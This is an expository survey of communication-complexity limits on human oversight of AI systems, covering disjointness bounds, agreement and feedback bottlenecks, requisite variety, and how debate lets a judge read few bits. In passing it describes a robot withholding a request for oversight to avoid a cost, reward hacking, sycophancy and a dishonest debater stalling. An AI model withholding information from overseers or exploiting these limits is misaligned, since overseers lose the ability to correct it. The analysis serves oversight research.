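Each bit the overseer doesn't send doubles the length of the system's answer. Miltersen and colleagues proved in 1998 that no protocol can avoid a steep trade-off of this kind. For any fraction δ and a long enough list of *n* entries, either the overseer must sometimes send at least δ × log₂ *n* bits, or the system must sometimes send at least *n*^(1 − 2δ) bits. If a million entries is long enough and δ is a tenth, an overseer who always sends fewer than 2 bits must sometimes receive about 65,000 bits. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* proves this for protocols without randomness and notes that the result also holds for randomized protocols that occasionally make mistakes.

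Pătrașcu (2010), in *Unifying the Landscape of Cell-Probe Lower Bounds*, proved a similar result for two parties when one has a much smaller set than the other. Suppose the overseer would accept 1,024 of the 1,048,576 schemes. The overseer can name them all in 20,480 bits, at 20 bits each, and the system can then reply with a match. The theorem's corresponding benchmark for the overseer is about 10,000 bits. The smaller the fraction of this the overseer sends, the closer the system must come to sending a million bits.

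The theorems therefore support the claim that an overseer must read a lot about what is possible if they say little about what they want. Sending preferences may require less communication overall if the preferences remain useful for later decisions. A million bits of preferences used for 10,000 decisions about the same list of outcomes would average about 100 bits per decision, whereas the system might have to report what is feasible each time.

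### How common the difficult cases are

The million-bit bound describes the worst case, and many cases are much easier. If every scheme had an even chance of being feasible and, independently, an even chance of being acceptable, a match would be almost certain. Even with 100 schemes, the probability of finding none would be less than one in a trillion. The parties could assume without communicating that a match exists and almost always be right, although they would still have to find it.

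More generally, Babai and colleagues showed in 1986 that if the two lists are statistically independent, the average number of bits needed is at most proportional to √*m* × log₂ *m*. For the flood scheme this expression is about 20,000, a fiftieth of the worst-case figure, though the exact number of bits also depends on a constant factor.

The parties also need to communicate less when their lists are short. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a result by Håstad and Wigderson for two parties who each have a list of *k* schemes. With shared randomness, they can test whether the lists overlap using a number of bits proportional to *k*, however many schemes they could have chosen from. They start with a long shared sequence of random sets of schemes, and the overseer announces the position of the first set that contains every acceptable scheme. Each scheme has an even chance of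 being in any given set, so the overseer has to search about 2^*k* sets and needs about *k* bits to announce the position. The system can then cross off any feasible scheme outside that set, which removes about half of its schemes if the lists have nothing in common. The system does the same with its remaining schemes, and the messages roughly halve in length as the lists shrink. The search could take impossibly long, but communication complexity does not count search time.

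An overseer whose wishes follow a simple rule can send even fewer bits. Suppose the overseer judges each of the 20 flood decisions separately, and for each one either insists on "yes", insists on "no" or has no preference. There are 3^20 combinations of these wishes, so the overseer can describe any of them in 32 bits. The system can then search its own list for a match without further help. The million-bit bound applies only if the acceptable schemes may form any pattern, for example because the merits of raising one wall depend on all the other decisions in ways that no short rule can describe.

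In difficult cases, the two lists must also have almost no entries in common. To prove the bound for protocols that can make mistakes, Razborov used lists that each contain a quarter of all the entries and share either one entry or none. Two lists of that length chosen independently would share about 65,000 of the flood schemes. Such long lists could have so little overlap if a city had already adopted every scheme that was both feasible and welcome, so that each remaining scheme failed at least one of those tests. The theorems cannot establish how often overseers of AI systems will face decisions like this.

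### When knowledge and preferences combine

Some oversight problems fit the price theorem well. Suppose only the system knows what each flood scheme would cost, and only the overseer knows its value to the city. The best scheme has the greatest value minus cost, so the system is like a builder and the overseer is like a customer. If any costs and values are possible, Nisan and Segal's result implies that the system and the overseer must reveal 1,048,575 numbers to be sure of finding the best of the 1,048,576 schemes.

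Tong's warehouse is different, because the effect of the robot's information on the value of an action depends on what the operator wants. For the operator in the example, a faulty bracket lowers the value of the grab by 1,270 points, from +430 to −840. For an operator who minded accidents a tenth as much, it would lower the value by 514 points, from +430 to −84. If the value were the sum of one amount known to the robot and another known to the operator, the fault would lower it equally for both operators. Tong instead multiplies the probability of each result, which the robot knows, by its worth, which the operator knows, and adds up the products.

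Economists call values interdependent when one party's private information affects how much another party should want something. Segal shows that prices can then fail to reveal the relevant information. In an example he takes from Feigenbaum and colleagues, two people each toss a coin in private and can trade a security that pays 1 if the coins match and 0 if they do not. Each person sees an even chance of a match and is willing to trade at a price of ½, so neither learns anything about the other's coin from the price. If they shared their results, they would know exactly what the security was worth. Segal also gives the example of a car company in which the marketing manager knows which car body will sell well and the manufacturing manager knows which will be cheap to make. With one bit from either manager, the other would know whether these are the same body.

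Communication can also be unnecessary even when prices would depend on private information. If an object is worth the same to everyone, nobody has to say anything, because every allocation is efficient. Its market price would still generally reflect what people privately know about its quality. When values are interdependent, prices are therefore an unreliable guide to how much the parties must communicate.

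The disjointness bound does not have this problem, because it assumes nothing about how values add up and requires only that the answer depend on both private lists. But because it is so general, it gives less guidance about what the messages must contain, whereas the price theorem identifies particular numbers that any successful conversation reveals.

The price theorem can sometimes apply again if the parties choose among outcomes, such as "the item arrives quickly and nothing falls", instead of among actions, such as "grab the item at speed". The system would then privately know which outcomes it can bring about and at what cost, and the overseer would privately know what they are worth. However, the list of outcomes may be far longer than the list of actions. The eight flood plans in the earlier example each had 1,000 yes-or-no consequences, so there are 2^1000 conceivable outcomes, although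 only eight are available. Naming an outcome from the full list takes 1,000 bits, compared with 3 bits for naming one of the eight plans.

The overseer also has to understand the entries on the list. Tong describes the warehouse outcomes in terms the operator can observe, such as dropped items and blocked aisles, so the operator does not need to know what a shelf bracket is. If a system's actions had consequences that people had no words for, the system would first have to explain them, and the 20 bits for naming an option do not include that explanation.

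### When the system can predict the overseer

The bounds weaken as the system learns what the overseer wants. If it has narrowed the overseer's list to 1,000 possibilities, the overseer needs only 10 bits to identify the right one. If it knows the list exactly, it can choose correctly without any communication. The mixed cases in the disjointness proof would then be impossible.

A decision-maker who knows how preferences are distributed can sometimes choose well without knowing any individual's. Segal uses the example of a government deciding whether to provide a public good to show how coercion can reduce the communication needed. Suppose each of a city's million residents has an even chance of wanting a flood barrier, and the barrier is worth building if at least 400,000 of them want it. About 500,000 almost certainly will, so the city can build it without asking anyone. But to prove that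 the barrier is worthwhile, the city would have to identify 400,000 people who want it. By Segal's bound, a protocol that did this even half the time would need about 400,000 bits.

In another of Segal's examples, giving one person the authority to choose replaces communication between two people. Each likes a few of *K* options, and they are unlikely to like any of the same ones, so one of them names an option they like. If *K* is 1,048,576 and each person likes any given option with probability 1 in 4,096, there is about a 94% chance that there is no option that both like, in which case this choice is as good as any. Naming it takes 20 bits, while proving that nothing better exists would take several hundred.

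Giving one side the authority to decide is less likely to work in oversight than in Segal's example, where an option that only one person likes still has some value. A flood scheme that the overseer likes but nobody can build has no value, and one that the system can build but the overseer would reject may do harm. Letting one side decide therefore works only if that side can predict most of what the other knows. When the system is much better informed than its overseer, this would usually mean that the system has to predict the overseer's preferences.

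An overseer who leaves the choice to such a system relies on trust instead of communication. The system can make the right choice without the overseer reading anything, but then the exchange gives the overseer no evidence that the prediction was correct. Any reason to believe the choice is right would have to come from elsewhere, such as the system's record on earlier decisions.

Tong's example illustrates the harm that unsupported trust can do. The operator believes there is a 30% chance that a bracket is faulty, which makes the grab worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 points on average. With no further information, the operator therefore lets it go ahead. In the 30% of cases where the bracket is faulty, the average result is −840. The robot can ask for oversight, but it loses 100 points by doing so. If the operator would trust it anyway, asking achieves nothing, so the robot stays silent.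 If both understand that a request, which is only one bit long, means the bracket is faulty, the operator will stop the grab. Tong calculates that this shared understanding is worth an average of 96 points compared with never asking, even allowing for the robot's uncertainty about the operator's values.

### Theorems, analogies and published work

The disjointness bound, the trade-off between sending and receiving, and the price theorem are proven for idealized parties. Treating an overseer and an AI system as those parties is an analogy. The analogy is most convincing when the system has inspected something that people have not, many combinations of choices are possible, and the merits of each are hard to predict. It is weakest for routine decisions, where the system can guess what people want or could learn it from a few simple rules.

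The analogy also assumes that the overseer already has a complete list of wishes. People often work out what they would accept only after seeing a proposal, so an overseer might be unable to send the list even if the system could receive it. The theorems' bit counts would still be correct, but the overseer would be less able to reduce their reading by sending more.

No paper found so far fully applies the economic bounds to human oversight, although several cover parts of the problem. In Tong's model, both the overseer and the system have private knowledge, but the main results concern when the system should ask for help and when the overseer should step in, not how many bits they need to exchange. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) proves communication bounds for people and AI systems that are trying to reach agreement. *Debate is efficient with your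 time* (2026) measures how little human judgement debate needs, rather than the total information exchanged. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, another part of the AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists open problems about what strategic AI systems would choose to reveal and how to design mechanisms that improve disclosure, but it does not include the minimum size of the message space.

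## The view that conveying human values is the bottleneck

Overseers can read less about what is possible if they tell the system more about what they want, but some researchers doubt people can convey nearly enough about their values. Several recent papers try to prove limits on communication between people and AI systems without starting from markets.

### Agreement on many objectives

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement among *N* parties, some human and some AI, about *M* objectives. Each objective scores every possible situation from 0 to 1, for example by how safe a flood scheme would be. The parties do not know exactly which situation they are in, so each calculates an expected score from what it knows. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of parties, the probability that the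 two expected scores differ by at most ε is greater than 1 − δ. If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, an overseer's expected score of 0.70 is close enough to a system's 0.705, and gaps larger than 0.01 must occur less than 5% of the time.

All the parties are honest and rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact. If agreement is costly even under these conditions, Nayebi argues, it can only be harder for real people and systems. The general lower bound is that, in some cases, any protocol must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

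*M* × *N*² × log₂(1/ε).

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, proves this with an example about adding numbers. In simplified form, with one overseer and one system, each privately holds a number between 0 and 1 for each objective, and the score is the average of the two. To agree on the score to within 0.01, each must know the other's number to within about 0.02, which takes about 5 bits. Halving the tolerance takes one more bit, which is why the bound contains log₂(1/ε). Each objective has its own numbers, so a hundred objectives take a hundred times as many bits as one.

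For two parties, a hundred objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives 100 × 4 × 6.64, or about 2,660 bits. The theorem does not specify a constant factor, and the example itself guarantees only about 500 bits. The next table ignores the constant factor and converts the formula's results into amounts of plain text.

| Objectives | Bits | Words of plain text | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
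| 100 | 2,660 | 55 | 14 seconds |
| 1 million | 26.6 million | 550,000 | 38 hours |
| 1 billion | 26.6 billion | 550 million | over 4 years without a break |

The bound is therefore modest unless there are a great many objectives. Nayebi points out that there could be exponentially many, for example if their number grew in proportion to the number of possible situations. But the example also requires the objectives to be unrelated, so that learning the overseer's number for one doesn't help predict the next. People's values are usually more predictable, and someone who objects to flooding one school will probably object to flooding another.

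The step from two parties to many is less secure. Nayebi's proof calculates how many bits one pair must exchange and adds this up over all pairs, as if nothing one pair exchanged could help another. With 101 parties and one objective, there are 5,050 pairs, which at 5 bits each comes to about 25,000 bits. But one party could act as coordinator. The other 100 each round their number to one of 50 values and send it in 6 bits, and the coordinator sends each of them the total in 13 bits. Everyone then combines the total with their own exact number, and all their expected scores are within 0.01 of each other after 1,900 bits. The example therefore does not establish growth with *N*². The case of one overseer and one system is unaffected because it has only one pair.

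The model also does not separate values from facts. All parties know the objectives and exchange information about the situation, so an overseer's values enter only if they are treated as part of that situation. In the example about adding numbers, the overseer and the system must each learn the other's number, so the bound gives no reason to think that conveying information from human to system is harder than the reverse.

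### Different beliefs about many situations

Nayebi obtains a much larger bound for parties who start with different beliefs. Let *D* be the number of possible situations, and let ν measure how far apart the parties' initial beliefs are, with 0 meaning that they are the same. The bound is then proportional to

*M* × *N*² × (*D* × ν + log₂(1/ε)).

With a hundred objectives, two parties, 1,048,576 situations and ν = 0.1, this comes to about 42 million bits instead of 2,660. Roughly speaking, the parties now have to bring their beliefs about each situation into line. The larger bound requires four further conditions:

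- If we link any two situations that one of the parties cannot tell apart, a chain of links connects every situation to every other.
- Only one such chain connects any two situations, so removing a link would break the connection.
- No single bit is more than a fixed number of times as likely to be sent in one situation as in another.
- The parties first settle their differences in belief by satisfying a particular set of equations, and only then work towards agreement on the scores.

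The second condition excludes many ordinary cases. In the table of Ana's and Ben's valuations, two chains lead from the tie at 1 to the tie at 2, one through each of the mixed cases. This bound requires those mixed cases to be impossible, but the economic bounds rely on them being possible. The third condition excludes plain statements of fact. A truthful warehouse robot would never report a sound bracket as faulty, so the report "faulty" is infinitely more likely when the bracket is faulty than when it is sound. The larger bound therefore covers parties who exchange hints that gradually shift each other's beliefs. An overseer and a system who can simply state what they know may need far fewer bits.

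Nayebi cites a 2005 result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who showed that two parties with the same initial beliefs need a number of messages at most proportional to 1/(δε²), regardless of how many situations are possible. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 1/(δε²) equals 200,000.

For parties who start with different beliefs, Nayebi gives a protocol that always leads to agreement. The parties take turns to announce their current expected scores. As long as they disagree, some announcement will eventually surprise somebody, who can then rule out a few situations. There are only *D* situations, so this cannot go on forever, and once the parties have ruled out enough of them they can construct shared beliefs and apply Aaronson's method. The number of messages is at most proportional to

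*M* × *N*² × *D* + *M*³ × *N*⁷ / (ε²δ²).

Each message can be as short as "high", "medium" or "low", but for two parties and a hundred objectives, with the same ε and δ, the second term alone is about 500 trillion. Nayebi describes the lower and upper bounds as closely matched for broad classes of protocols, up to polynomial terms. In this case, those terms account for the gap between a lower bound of millions of bits and an upper bound of hundreds of trillions of messages, so the bounds give little indication of what an actual overseer would need.

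Parties with limited computing power also have trouble with rare dangers. If they estimate each other's beliefs by sampling situations at random, they need about a million samples on average to encounter a one-in-a-million hazard. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people intended, is unavoidable somewhere in a large enough set of situations, and that oversight should concentrate on the situations where mistakes matter most. The sampling argument does not apply to parties who have some idea where to look, such as an engineer who suspects that a particular valve will jam and can test it.

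### A short list of values

Nayebi's main practical conclusion is that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode everything they care about. A follow-up paper proposes such a set for corrigibility, meaning a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

The general bound gives only weak support for this advice. Its formula gives about 550 words for a thousand objectives, so nobody would need to shorten even a list that long to save communication. The support is stronger where the conditions of the larger bound hold, because each objective then requires hundreds of thousands of bits, and cutting a hundred objectives to ten would save nine tenths of the total. Both bounds also concern worst cases. They show that some objectives and beliefs take a lot of communication to agree on, but not whether human values are among them.

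Agreement is also different from obedience. If an overseer thinks a flood scheme is dangerous and the system thinks it is safe, they can reach agreement if the overseer adopts the system's view. When both are honest and rational, this is often the right outcome, since the system may have better evidence. But the definition is satisfied equally well whichever of them changes their mind. A system can also obey without agreeing. A robot that stops whenever its operator presses a button needs to receive only 1 bit, even if it still expects the action to go well. Nayebi notes that the parties could agree on the best action instead of on expected scores, which may require less communication, but this version also gives the overseer's opinion no priority over the system's.

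### How much human feedback can carry

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) looks at the flow of information from human to system. What a person wants shapes their judgement, which then shapes an answer, such as a rating. Information can be lost at both steps, and the step that carries less limits how much reaches the system. Someone might form a detailed opinion of two flood plans, but if they can only click on the better one, the system receives at most 1 bit.

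Cao's lower bound on error starts with *G* equally likely goals, where an action that suits one goal is wrong for all the others. Before any feedback, the system lacks log₂ *G* bits of information about the goal. If the feedback carries *C* bits on average, the system still lacks at least log₂ *G* − *C*.

Now let the system guess the goal, and call the probability of a wrong guess *P*. A helper who knew the goal could fill the gap by using 1 bit to tell the system whether its guess was right and, only if it was wrong, up to log₂ *G* more bits to name the right goal. On average this takes at most 1 + *P* × log₂ *G* bits, which must be enough to cover what the system lacks. Rearranging gives

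*P* ≥ 1 − (*C* + 1) / log₂ *G*.

This is a standard result called Fano's inequality. With 10 bits of feedback and 2^20 goals, the system must be wrong at least 1 − 11/20, or 45%, of the time. Since the 10 bits are an average, feedback could come close to this minimum by fully specifying the goal half the time and being blank otherwise, for an error rate of 50%. If the feedback were instead always exactly 10 bits long, there would be only 1,024 possible messages for 1,048,576 goals, and the system would be wrong at least 99.9% of the time.

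Reducing the error to 5% would require at least 18 bits of feedback, or at least 37 bits with 2^40 goals. Cao infers that a system serving people with many different values needs a correspondingly better channel from those people.

How much the errors matter depends on how different the goals are. Cao multiplies the error rate by the smallest loss a wrong choice can cause, which gives a minimum expected loss. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten projects, so identifying someone's ranking takes about 22 bits. But two rankings may disagree on only one of the 45 pairs of projects. With 10 bits of feedback, the system picks a wrong ranking at least half the time, but if the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, the minimum expected loss is only about 1%. A large number of possible goals is therefore a problem only if confusing them has serious consequences.

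### Whether more labels help

A label is one piece of feedback, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. Cao argues that adding labels cannot by itself push the error below the floor, because the formula does not contain the number of labels. In the proof, however, the system can use only one label about the goal it is trying to serve. When Cao adds more labels, each comes with a new goal drawn independently of the others, so earlier labels don't help the system with its current goal, however many there are.

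If the goal stays the same, *m* labels can carry up to *m* × *C* bits about it, and the floor becomes 1 − (*mC* + 1) / log₂ *G*. With 10 bits per label and 2^20 goals, it falls from 45% after one label to zero after two. Even yes-or-no answers soon add up:

| Yes-or-no answers about the same goal | Lowest possible error rate by the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 19 | 0% |

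Twenty reliable answers to well-chosen questions are enough to identify one of the 2^20 goals. The claim that more labels cannot help therefore holds only if the goal changes each time. A person's wishes vary from task to task, but much of what they care about stays the same, and a system can learn that part from many small pieces of feedback.

More labels may also fail because two different goals can lead a person to give the same answers to every question asked. An overseer who never notices whether a flood scheme lets salt water into the wells will give the same ratings whether or not they care about the wells. Better questions or explanations could reveal the difference, but more answers to the same questions could not. Cao suggests that once a system has learned all it can about people's goals from their feedback, further training makes it fit the quirks of the feedback instead. This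 might help explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. The account is plausible where raters consistently reward flattery, and it does not require the goal to keep changing.

Cao also uses the same capacity to derive an upper limit on the error. At 10 bits per label, the part that depends on capacity is more than 100%, so the limit guarantees nothing about how well the system will do.

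### Communication between unequal parties

Overseers may also struggle to receive information, because they cannot make all the distinctions that the system makes. Nixon (2026) studies this in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* using rate-distortion theory, which relates the number of bits in a message to how accurately it conveys something. The two parties have different amounts of memory, and the one with less memory cannot distinguish some sequences of events that the other can.

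For instance, a flood-control system might distinguish eight kinds of storm while its overseer distinguishes only "mild" and "severe", with four kinds in each category. If each kind needs a different response and the overseer must choose it, the system must send 2 bits to identify which of the four it is. With only 1 bit, two kinds of severe storm would produce the same message, so the overseer would respond wrongly to at least one of them.

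In general, the critical rate is log₂ of the number of categories the sender can distinguish, minus log₂ of the number the receiver can. Below this rate, no encoding can remove all misunderstanding, as long as the cases the receiver confuses actually occur and the sender would treat them differently. In one of Nixon's simulated environments, the sender distinguished 781 categories and the receiver 289, so the critical rate was 1.43 bits per step.

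Some categories come up much more often than others, so the average can be far lower. Nixon calculated that the sender's extra information averaged 0.29 bits per step when actions were random and 0.08, or about one bit every twelve steps, when they were nearly optimal. But a practical code can need much more than the critical rate. In a stricter test, which allowed less misunderstanding for longer tasks, the critical rate ranged from 0.43 to 2.29 bits per step, while the code needed between 5 and 12.

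A better-equipped receiver can help more than a faster channel. Nixon also used a standard test problem in which a rover checks rocks and decides which to sample. With the least possible memory, the receiver had a misunderstanding score above 0.73 when the channel's rate was below the critical rate, and the score fell only to 0.52 when the rate was above it. Doubling the receiver's memory lowered the score to 0.17.

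This theory is limited in two ways as a guide to steering a system. First, Nixon measures distortion by how far the receiver's beliefs, intended actions and expectations of success differ from the sender's. If the sender is the AI system, low distortion means that the person has understood and adopted the system's plan, but an overseer may want to reject that plan. Second, Nixon applies the critical rate to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system on people's choices between its answers. Each choice carries a bit or two from the person to the system, but the theorem is about the bits sent from the system to the person.

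Nobody has yet counted the categories that a person or a large AI model can distinguish, so the theory gives no figure for a real overseer. Nixon describes the applications to human feedback and debate as qualitative, and adds that the critical rate includes distinctions that don't affect the decision. If all four kinds of severe storm called for closing the same gates, the overseer would not need to know which one was coming.

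### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An older argument concerns the number of different responses an overseer can make. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) set out his law of requisite variety. A regulator, such as a thermostat, is meant to keep something steady despite disturbances. Variety is the number of different disturbances, responses or outcomes, or the base-2 logarithm of that number.

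For example, a regulator might have four settings for a set of flood gates and face eight possible storms. Ashby assumes that under any one setting, different storms lead to different water levels. Each setting can then produce a given level in only one storm, so four settings can produce it in at most four storms. The eight storms must therefore lead to at least two levels. In bits, the storms have a variety of 3 and the settings a variety of 2, which leaves at least 1 bit of variety in the water level.

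Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for buffering, which reduces variety without any response from the regulator:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − buffering.

If a sea wall absorbed half the differences between the storms, it would provide 1 bit of buffering, and four gate settings could be enough to keep the water at one level. People often state the law without the buffering term, saying that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web notes that this stronger version does not hold in general. A bacterium, for example, can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

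The stronger version would be a problem for overseers, who have far fewer possible responses than a capable system has possible actions. It reappears in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes cybernetics as a foundation for studying AI agents. According to that paper, a regulator with fewer possible states than its environment cannot neutralize every disturbance. This is true only if different disturbances require different responses. If closing all the flood gates keeps a city dry in any storm, one setting is enough. Likewise, a single stop button can deal with a million kinds of misbehaviour by a warehouse robot if stopping is always safe. The button would be much less useful for a system operating flood gates during a storm, when stopping could be dangerous.

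Other recent work applies the law to audits. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit is not enough on its own to oversee a group of AI agents, because it happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents in companies, repeats the argument. The conclusion is sound when an agent's later behaviour depends on events that the auditor could not foresee and nobody can step in afterwards. But an audit can also have lasting effects. An auditor who permanently removes an agent's access to the company's bank account limits the damage the agent can do from then on, without further attention.

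*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* also argues that a regulator can enforce a legal requirement only if somebody measures whether the agents are meeting it, passes on the result, and has a rule for deciding when to intervene. A company could keep millions of bits of records about its agents and still be unable to tell whether they had broken the law, if the records left out the relevant fact.

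The variety that the law requires can also come from more than one person. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to the whole system that people use to pursue their goals, including their tools, staff and organizations. Only the variety that this system actually uses counts. A powerful heater provides little control if its owner has set it never to run at full power, or if its thermostat checks the temperature once a year. On this account, people could keep up with a very capable AI system by using other AI systems to watch it and respond.

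However, Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in delegation between the variety of a subordinate and its alignment with the goals of those in charge. A delivery company that lets its drivers choose their own routes can cope with more kinds of road closure, but the drivers also gain more ways to work against the company's interests. If the company restricts them to approved routes, it loses some of that flexibility. An overseer who relies on AI monitors faces the same trade-off, because giving the monitors more freedom helps them handle unexpected behaviour but also means the overseer has more to check in the monitors themselves.

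## The view that an overseer need read very little: debate and checkable proofs

Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, could greatly reduce what an overseer has to read, because the overseer may need to look only at the point on which the two finally disagree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, each give an answer to a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner.

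Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. If she switched to Hawaii, she would be conceding, because Bali would still have been a good enough reply to Alaska.

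The full case for the best destination would cover every place, objection and reply, but the debate follows only one path through these arguments. If both debaters are strong, the path they choose is evidence about the arguments they leave out, just as one game of Go between two experts is evidence about which of them is better. A novice can tell who won the game by counting the score, without understanding the moves.

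For debate to work, it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews early experiments with judges, which had mixed results. The theory of debate concerns how much a judge could achieve if the claim were true.

### Settling long computations with short debates

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,048,576. The right answer is 82,025, but Alice says 82,026. The judge cannot count them all, so the rules require Alice to say how many primes are in the lower half of the range. If she correctly says 43,390, she is committed to 38,636 in the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice must split it the same way. After 20 halvings, Alice's error is narrowed to a single number, and the judge tests whether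 it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test. Doubling the range would add only one round.

The same method works for any computation that follows fixed rules and uses a moderate amount of memory. A computer with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2^100 steps before it has to repeat an earlier state. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through the run, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue with that half. After 100 rounds their disagreement has narrowed to one step, which the judge can check. The judge has read about 10,000 bits, although nobody could read a record of all 2^100 steps.

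A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its cube. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can decide with memory limited in the same way, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues show that a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly decide any PSPACE question if both debaters play as well as possible. A judge who only checks a proposed answer and its supporting evidence, with no opponent to find mistakes, can decide only questions in the class NP, all of which are also in PSPACE.

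The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for debates between real AI systems. The result also depends on the rules of the debate. In the primes example, Alice has to commit to a total for each half, which lets Bob narrow down the disagreement quickly. Debaters who can only reveal one fact at a time may take much longer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a worst case in which a debate needs as many rounds as there are relevant facts. A dishonest debater can then stall by raising new points until the judge runs out of patience and relies on a first impression.

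### The number of bits the judge must read

A judge who works in polynomial time might still have to read millions of bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* shows how far this can fall. The question is a function *f* that gives a yes-or-no answer for every possible input of *n* bits. For instance, the input could be a million facts about a flood scheme, and *f* could specify whether a scheme with those facts meets the city's building rules. The debate works as follows:

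- Everyone knows the function *f*, and both debaters see the whole input.
- One debater argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and they take turns writing bits in a transcript.
- The judge reads some bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each one in light of those already read, and gives a verdict.
- The debater with the right answer must always be able to win, whatever the other one writes.

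The debate query complexity of *f* is the number of bits the judge reads in the worst case, under whichever rules meeting these conditions make that number smallest. The transcript can be as long as the debaters like. The complexity never exceeds *n*, because the judge could read the whole input and work out the answer alone.

The judge usually has to read at least log₂ *n* bits. The first bit the judge reads is always in the same place. The second can be in either of two places, depending on the first, and the third in any of four. A judge who reads ℓ bits therefore has only

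1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ − 1) = 2^ℓ − 1

places to look, even across all possible debates. Suppose one bit of the input is not among these places. Changing it can never affect the verdict, so it cannot affect which debater is able to force a win. But if the right answer sometimes depends on that bit, changing it should sometimes change the winner. The places must therefore include every bit of the input that matters. If all *n* bits matter, 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least *n*, so ℓ must be greater than log₂ *n*. For a million facts, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. Judges who choose places at random and can be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3.

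### Cross-examination

A method called cross-examination comes close to this minimum. It represents the function as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a simple rule. An AND gate gives 1 if both bits are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts them all or gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
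3. The judge reads the gate's number, the output Alice gave for it and the two bits that feed into it. If the output breaks the gate's rule, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice wins.

Suppose a district stays dry in a storm if its barrier is up or its pump works, and a city stays dry if both its districts do. Both pumps are broken, and only the north district's barrier is up. Alice wants to convince the judge that the city will stay dry, and the table shows two ways she could lie.

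| Gate | Correct output | Alice's first option | Alice's second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. North stays dry: barrier OR pump | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. South stays dry: barrier OR pump | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. City stays dry: gate 1 AND gate 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice chooses the first option, Bob points to gate 2, where 0 OR 0 cannot give 1. If she chooses the second, he points to gate 3, where 1 AND 0 cannot give 1. No other option works for Alice, because if every gate's output followed from its inputs, the final output would be correct. Bob cannot win by lying either, since if he points to a gate that follows its rule, the judge sees that it does.

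A circuit with *s* gates needs log₂ *s* bits for the gate's number. The judge then reads 1 bit for its output and 2 for its inputs, so the total is

log₂ *s* + 3.

For the three gates in the example, this is 5 bits after rounding up, so the judge would do better to read the four facts about barriers and pumps. The savings come with larger circuits:

| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads |
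|---|---|
| 1 million | 23 |
| 1 billion | 33 |
| 1 trillion (10^12) | 43 |
| 1 quadrillion | 53 |

For a trillion gates, log₂ 10^12 is about 39.9, which rounds up to 40, and adding 3 gives 43 bits. Alice's transcript would be a trillion bits long, and reading it as plain text would take a person more than 150 years. Of the 43 bits, 40 only identify the gate to check, and the judge then has to apply just one rule to two bits.

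Circuits with few layers allow an even shorter debate. Suppose 1,048,576 facts feed into 20 alternating layers of AND and OR gates, and Alice says the final output is 0. If the last gate is an AND, her claim means that at least one of its inputs is 0, and she points to it. That input comes from an OR gate. If Bob thinks this gate outputs 1, he must think at least one of its inputs is 1, and he points to that one. After 20 of these one-bit choices, the debaters reach a single fact, which the judge reads. The judge has read 21 bits, two fewer than with cross-examination, and the lower bound shows that no method can use fewer.

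### The PSPACE/poly theorem

The main theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* is that the functions a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log₂ *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is like PSPACE, except that the computer also gets a hint that depends only on the input's length. The hint's length can grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

Debate can handle all these functions because the debaters can take over the judge's calculation. Suppose the judge in an ordinary debate must read everything and carry out a calculation with a billion gates. Alice can write out that calculation as well, and Bob can point to an error in it. The judge then checks one gate and reads 33 bits instead of the whole debate.

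In the other direction, suppose a judge reads *c* × log₂ *n* bits for some fixed number *c*. The judge then has fewer than *n*^*c* places to look. The debaters can leave out any round the judge never reads, so the debate has moderate length. A table can list where the judge looks after each possible series of bits and what verdict follows. The table is short enough to serve as the hint, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

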